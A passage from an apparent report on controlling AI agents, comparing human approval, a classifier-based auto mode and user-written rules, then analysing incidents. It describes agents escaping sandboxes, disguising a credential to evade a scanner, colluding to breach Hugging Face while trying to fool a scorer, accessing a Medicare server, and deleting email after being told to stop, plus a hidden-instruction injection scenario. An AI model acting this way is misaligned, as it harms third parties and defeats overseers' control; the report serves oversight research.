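| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
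| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have added little. If a refusal from either one had been enough to stop a command, they would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%). The testers stopped only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. The drop may reflect fatigue or habit, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Planting several commands at random points in each session would show whether the same person becomes less careful.

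Anthropic sells auto mode and published these results when it announced that the mode would become the default. Its announcement doesn't list the commands, and a classifier designed to recognise dangerous commands should do best on clearly dangerous ones. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no figure for how often either reviewer refused ordinary requests in this study.

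The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting months of work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular team, but these effects would have to be very large to change the ranking, because the testers would have needed to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode.

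If the figure is even roughly right, real reviewers are close to the review-cost model's inattentive reviewer, whose $1 review only broke even.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's earlier engineering post gives auto mode's false positive and false negative rates for the classifier's quick first stage alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
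|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier's first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. Adding the second stage reduces this to about 40, but also lets through some actions that the first stage correctly flagged. Anthropic accepted missing more dangerous actions in return for far fewer interruptions.

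The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach and the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might try to overwrite the branch's history with a force push. The classifier identifies the force push as destructive but treats the user's request as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

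Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Its August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice assumes the reviewer knows the stakes and reads the command, which was not the testers' situation. Nobody has yet measured how many dangerous production changes such a reviewer would catch.

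Auto mode also stopped most attacks in adversarial tests by outside firms, though a deliberate attack is a different problem from an agent that misreads its user.

### When people's own rules say "ask"

Setting rules once, before the prompts begin, might avoid the problem of tired reviewers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 US adults who didn't work in software.

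Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day, which included sorting email and getting to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly about the trip.

One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

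| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan found that user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the gap with per-action approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over an 18-action day. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

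The rules protected people poorly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most overreach therefore triggered a prompt, and participants usually approved it.

| What happened to 245 overreach actions in the rules group | Actions |
|---|---|
| Participant approved it when asked | 133 |
| Participant refused it when asked | 66 |
| A "never" rule blocked it | 31 |
| An "allow" rule let it run | 15 |

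Choosing "ask" was reasonable for some categories, such as purchases. The day included both wanted and unwanted ones, so "never" would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. But both of the actions that accessed private information were overreach, and a "never" rule would have stopped them without affecting the task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule. The others didn't know in advance what would happen that day, and may have wanted to keep the option of allowing access.

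People also changed their minds when a request arrived. In 56 cases, participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never do a particular thing, but their rule was set to "ask", so they received a prompt. They approved 24 of the 56 requests.

People who had written rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the per-action group. Part of the gap is selection, since people who chose "never" received no prompts for that category and were probably the strictest. But even if every action settled by a rule counted as a refusal, the rules group would still have approved 54%. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already been careful, but this is a guess, since Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

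The way participants were recruited is a less likely explanation. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between the rules group and the per-action approval group was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them were in the rules group.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach. That includes a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the per-action group approved. Without that call, the approval rates are 32% for the per-action group and 61% for the rules group, so the gap doesn't depend on the call.

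Yan's automated reviewer worked differently from auto mode because it could only pass the actions it flagged to the participants. It flagged all seven overreach actions, and the participants approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the airport ride that the user had asked for. Yan's study is consistent with Anthropic's finding that a classifier catches more than people do, since both found that a model recognised most of the bad actions and that people let many of them through.

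A real product would also have to work out which tools each rule covers. Yan built a classifier for this and tested it separately on 120 tools. With simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. The experiment used assignments that Yan had checked by hand, so its results don't include these errors.

Yan suggests that a product could turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person, and ask the user to confirm each rule. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Yan's confirmation step is a safeguard, but a tired user could approve the rule out of habit too.

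### Why people scored 14% in one study and 60% in another

Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of harmful requests, and Yan's per-action group stopped 60%. An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what reviewers could see, which helps explain the difference.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request to an earlier step and to the user's restriction.

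Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different amount or arrangement of information. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
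| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the action's effect seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, the data are also consistent with no benefit. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fullest displays, so the arrangement made no difference.

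The three studies differ in at least five ways that could affect how many harmful requests people stop.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's per-action group | Hossain and colleagues' volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | One planted in each session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Description | A command | Plain language, with the data, recipient or amount | From a short description to the full history |
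| Participants | Professional testers | Adults outside the software industry | Volunteers from social media |
| Length | More than 50 prompts in some sessions | 18 actions | 12 decisions |
| Main job | Coding | Supervising the assistant | Reviewing requests |
| Harmful requests stopped | 13.6% | 60% | 45% to 76% |

Session length can't explain most of the gap. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands.

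The description probably matters more, because a command often doesn't make its effects clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Yan's participants read descriptions that stated the effect directly, such as "Read your private messages". But the description probably isn't the whole explanation, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests with only a short description, and Anthropic considered its commands clearly dangerous.

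People may also need some sign that closer checking is worthwhile. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones yet felt confident in their judgement. The study concerned finished code rather than permission prompts, but a dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones is similar to a silent fault, because the reviewer gets no cue to slow down.

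Harmful requests were much more common in the two studies where people did well. Someone who has just seen the assistant try to read their bank transactions has good reason to examine the next request. Anthropic's testers may have seen dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one. None of the three studies varied how often harmful requests appeared, and Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies do.

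People may be unable to sustain high detection rates when harm is rare. With the fullest display, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 75.8% of harmful requests and refused 14.2% of legitimate ones. A developer who applied the same standard to 5,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, would catch about eight of the harmful requests and refuse about 700 legitimate ones. Few people would work that way for long. They would become less suspicious and then miss more of the harmful requests. At the error rates in Anthropic's engineering post, auto mode would also catch about eight harmful requests but would wrongly block only about 20 legitimate ones.

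The participants' backgrounds or main task might also explain the difference, but neither explanation has been tested. People outside the software industry did better than professional testers, so technical knowledge doesn't seem to be enough. More plausibly, the testers did worse because they had code to finish and each prompt interrupted them, while the other participants only had to judge requests. Researchers could test this by showing identical prompts to similar people and giving only half of them a coding task.

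Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to how a developer performs in a long session, because its conditions were closer to ordinary work. The figures from Yan and from Hossain and colleagues are closer to what an attentive person can do with a clear description and no other task. An operator could bring reviewers closer to those conditions by sending them fewer requests and explaining what each one would do.

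In a test without any people involved, Hossain and colleagues also evaluated a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 legitimate cases. When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. With a complete record of what the agent had done, the monitor caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but with gaps in the record it caught only 64%.

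### Where to put a confirmation

If people can review only a few requests closely, an operator has to choose when to ask them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem.

Researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents. Most participants checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps from the beginning to find the error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from that point. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

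Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model of the user's time. In simplified form, the expected time added by each stretch of work between two confirmations is:

time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find and correct it + time to redo the work)

Frequent confirmations take more time, but errors take longer to correct when confirmations are infrequent. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the confirmation schedule with the lowest expected total time.

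One task was a 12-step image edit in which the agent got each step right 91% of the time and took about 10 seconds per step. It would complete all 12 steps correctly only about 32% of the time. If the agent made a mistake at step 2 and the user checked after step 4, it would have to redo three steps, which would take about 30 seconds. Checking only at the end would mean redoing 11 steps, or about 110 seconds of work.

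In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that did online shopping, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone tried each task both with the model's schedule of intermediate confirmations and with a single confirmation at the end. The schedule cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

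These results concern time and preference, not how many harmful actions people catch. The model assumes that users recognise an error when they check, but participants in the preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In the main experiment, six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one.

The model also treats every error as fixable by redoing the work. That is true of a badly edited image, but not of a payment or a published password. An irreversible action needs a check right before it, even if the schedule would place the next check later. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory confirmations for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Their schedule is therefore most useful for catching misunderstandings early in a long task, when correcting them saves the most work.

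### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

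Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm (a score of at least 7) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it themselves rather than being randomly assigned to it. They may have differed from other users in experience, projects or how much access they gave the agent. Auto mode also doesn't work with some older models, so the manual sessions may have included more work by models that make more mistakes.

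Many users had written rules that skip some approval prompts, so in some of the manual-approval sessions the user may never have had the chance to refuse the harmful action.

Different flagging rates in the two modes could also distort the comparison. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions while having slightly more harmful sessions overall. These flagging rates are invented, but the real ones could also differ between modes, for example if blocked attempts at dangerous actions were flagged even though they caused no harm.

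The comparison agrees with the tester study about which mode is safer, but it is much weaker evidence because, in the tester study, the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. To measure the effect in real use, Anthropic would need to randomly assign the mode among willing users and count serious harm across all their sessions, including those its safety systems didn't flag.

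## Incident reports: what failed when agents went beyond their task

Researchers running an experiment know in advance which action is harmful, but in a real incident somebody first has to notice that something has gone wrong, which can take much longer than the action itself. Four recent incidents have public accounts detailed enough to compare what the agent's task was, what it could access, which control failed, who noticed the problem, and what changed afterwards.

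| Case | Who ran the agent | Task | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post | OpenAI, in an internal evaluation | Improve on a public benchmark and report only to Slack | Published the result on GitHub |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, in a security test | Exploit flaws in practice targets | Broke into another company's servers |
| Medicare portal | Apparently OpenAI | Research public health spending | Read non-public files on a government server |
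| Deleted email | A safety researcher, on her own inbox | Confirm with her before acting | Deleted messages and didn't stop when told to |

### A result posted to the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model the company built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions for submitting results and opened a public pull request on GitHub.

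The sandbox was meant to block outside access, but the agent spent an hour finding a weakness in it. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they couldn't get out, so the sandbox had looked adequate until OpenAI tested a more persistent model in it.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, though it doesn't give a time. Other entrants had already seen it, so closing it couldn't undo the leak. Six later record-setting entries cite the pull request, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The leak did no obvious harm.

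In another case, a scanner blocked the same model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model disguised a credential so the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and said so in its comments to the user. OpenAI cites this as a reason to monitor whole runs as well as single actions.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated all the misses as low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage only because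 it timed out, so "low severity" describes the outcome better than the risk. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off safeguards included in the versions customers use and relied on sandboxes to contain the agents. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal service that many sandboxes shared.

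According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, agents got online through flaws in that service from July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure using Hugging Face logins exposed on the public internet and flaws in the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there and downloaded four private code repositories.

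OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a highly persistent model OpenAI used only for internal research. Greenblatt's own summary of the joint findings (2026), which has the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells.

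Impossible tasks were an important cause. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the correct answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the attack on Hugging Face was probably unnecessary even as a way to cheat.

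Removing impossible tasks should help under either explanation, but hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that are looking for information about the scorer.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and internet access that the rules didn't allow | Agents kept using the shared service |
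| June 27 | A monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |

Agents were online again on July 8 and set up a new message board that day. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, but the impossible tasks and the shared service were still there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or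 its significance in early July, although other staff had seen one.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. The company published its account on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems prompted another investigation. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the intrusion.

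Safety controls also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the attack data, so Hugging Face had to run an openly available model on its own servers.

OpenAI afterwards stopped all training and use of the internal model, removed the package service from the research environment and tightened network access. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity, whereas in June the run continued because nobody had decided that it needed to stop. Hugging Face, where the attack had spread over a weekend, changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

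OpenAI makes three claims about how its current safeguards would have performed:

- Its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
- Codex's auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.
- The harness and instructions used in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the benchmark.

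These results come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, some of which OpenAI calls preliminary. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked. Reviewing recorded actions can't show what the agents would have done if refused. OpenAI's long-running model had responded to one refusal by disguising a credential. An alert alone wouldn't have been enough either, since people investigated the June alert and let the run continue.

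### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent therefore had an ordinary reason to visit the site. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the portal as holding non-sensitive data such as spending figures.

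Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage, quotes the email OpenAI sent to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to the email, a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

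The server had a flaw, but it's unclear which control on the agent should have stopped it from using the flaw. OpenAI found the access while reviewing its models' activity, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI was running the agent itself.

The access took place on June 18 (June 19 in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released on November 23 to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had logged the access by August 12 but didn't email Services Australia until September 10. The email went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day, and they noticed it on September 11. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

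OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1, but the subject didn't come up. Antena 3 reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that OpenAI should have informed those affected much earlier.

The main changes so far are political. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the Australian government has accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator could evaluate models and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation next year. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches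 by their agents.

### The deleted email

An agent can do damage without exploiting a security flaw. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

The researcher noticed the problem as it happened, so better monitoring wouldn't have helped much. Both controls that failed were instructions to the model, not limits that the harness enforced. A login that could read mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox whether or not the model followed her instructions. A stop button in the harness would also have been more dependable than a message, because the harness can end the loop whatever the model does.

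Yan doesn't explain why the agent ignored her instructions. It may have lost the first during a long session, but that wouldn't explain why it ignored the second, which she had just sent.

### Three actions that auto mode stopped

Anthropic describes three near misses among its own staff.

| What Claude was doing | What it tried | What could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a report to an internal drive, which failed | Publishing the report on a public code-sharing site | A leak outside the company |
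| Working through a long session | Killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running containers) and deleting others | The loss of training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs |
| Setting up read-only access to billing | Using a role with full administrative control | Far more access than the user had requested |

Auto mode blocked each action before it ran, and Claude then found a safer route or asked the user. The first case closely resembles the GitHub post, since in both the agent met an obstacle and turned to a public site. The reviewing model blocked the action in Anthropic's case, whereas OpenAI's agent got past its sandbox.

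Anthropic chose these examples to support auto mode and doesn't say how many similar actions were not blocked. Another safeguard might have stopped some of the actions in these examples. For example, if Claude's login had been unable to grant full administrative control, the billing mistake would have failed even without review.

### How long detection took

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed | Delay |
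|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post | Date not given | OpenAI | Not given, though OpenAI closed the pull request "quickly" |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package service | June 26 | OpenAI, with an alert on June 27 and confirmation on July 5 | 1 day to the alert, 9 days to confirmation |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | At most 5 days |
| OpenAI links that attack to its own agents | July 11 | OpenAI, on July 20 | 9 days |
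| Medicare access | June 18 | OpenAI, by August 12 | At most 55 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | June 18 | Not applicable | 84 days |
| Deleted email | Date not given | The user, during the deletions | Almost none, but the agent continued |
| Anthropic's near misses | Dates not given | Auto mode, before the actions ran | None |

Agents can do a great deal in these intervals. OpenAI calculates that its agents went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A review the next morning would have been too late to prevent that. In the Medicare case, faster detection could have removed only part of the 84-day delay, because at least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI had logged the access.

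Noticing a problem sooner didn't always lead to a better outcome. The email user noticed almost immediately but couldn't stop the agent, and OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert but chose not to stop the run. An operator therefore needs to measure both how long it takes to notice a problem and how long it takes to stop the agent.

### Persistence, access and numbers

Longer runs give an agent more chances to make a mistake, and the OpenAI cases suggest that the risk at each step may also increase during a run, contrary to the simple calculation that gives every step the same chance of error. In the Hugging Face tests, agents were more likely to use the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget, and the chance could also rise with the difficulty of the task. The agents often turned to methods outside the rules as legitimate approaches failed.

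Training may have made this worse. OpenAI found cases where a model earned a reward after exploiting its environment, and this kind of probing became more common during one of the main model's training runs. An operator who lets an agent work for longer may need a stronger sandbox, even if the agent's tools stay the same.

The Hugging Face agents could do more than their access rights covered. They were permitted to work in a sandbox and install packages, but they found new logins and flaws, each of which let them reach more systems. An inspector who lists an agent's tools and credentials may therefore underestimate what it can do if it is good at finding security flaws. The email agent is a simpler case because it evidently already had permission to delete messages. Removing that unnecessary permission would have prevented the harm, but the Hugging Face agents also needed several independent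 barriers to contain them.

Running many agents at once makes a rare discovery more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%, but on average only 1.2 agents would get out. If the agents can share what they find, one success may be enough for all of them. One agent did share a discovery, posting 14 working Hugging Face logins it had found to the message board for others to use.

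In the Hugging Face case, the agents were persistent, numerous and working without the usual safeguards, often on impossible tasks, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. The GitHub post provides a limited comparison. OpenAI describes a single model escaping its sandbox in that case, so a persistent agent doesn't always need help from other agents.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

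METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This total isn't enough to estimate how likely an agent is to misbehave, because nobody knows how many comparable runs went well or how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported.

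Even what to count is debatable, because the attack on Hugging Face is one incident but about 700 agents took part. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests. If it launched 30,000, about 2.3% joined the attack. That share wouldn't be the chance that an isolated agent attacks someone, because many joined after reading other agents' messages.

Most of the detailed evidence also comes from agents that developers were running themselves. The Hugging Face tests provide evidence about whether a sandbox can hold a capable agent when other safeguards are off. They don't measure how often a customer's coding agent would attempt something similar with those safeguards on. The deleted email and Anthropic's near misses are closer to everyday use, but the public accounts of them are only a few sentences long.

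The number of blocked actions doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. Anthropic reports that since mid-May, a classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a software company, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, and many of the others may have prevented little harm. The number of known incidents also depends on how closely people look, as does the number of errors that reviewers catch.

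Outside investigations can make individual accounts more trustworthy. METR's team had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning in them. It took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, mostly studied one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

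METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and give outside experts enough access to run the models involved and examine their training data. Estimating how often incidents occur would also require developers to publish the number of comparable runs and let people check a random sample of the runs that triggered no alert.
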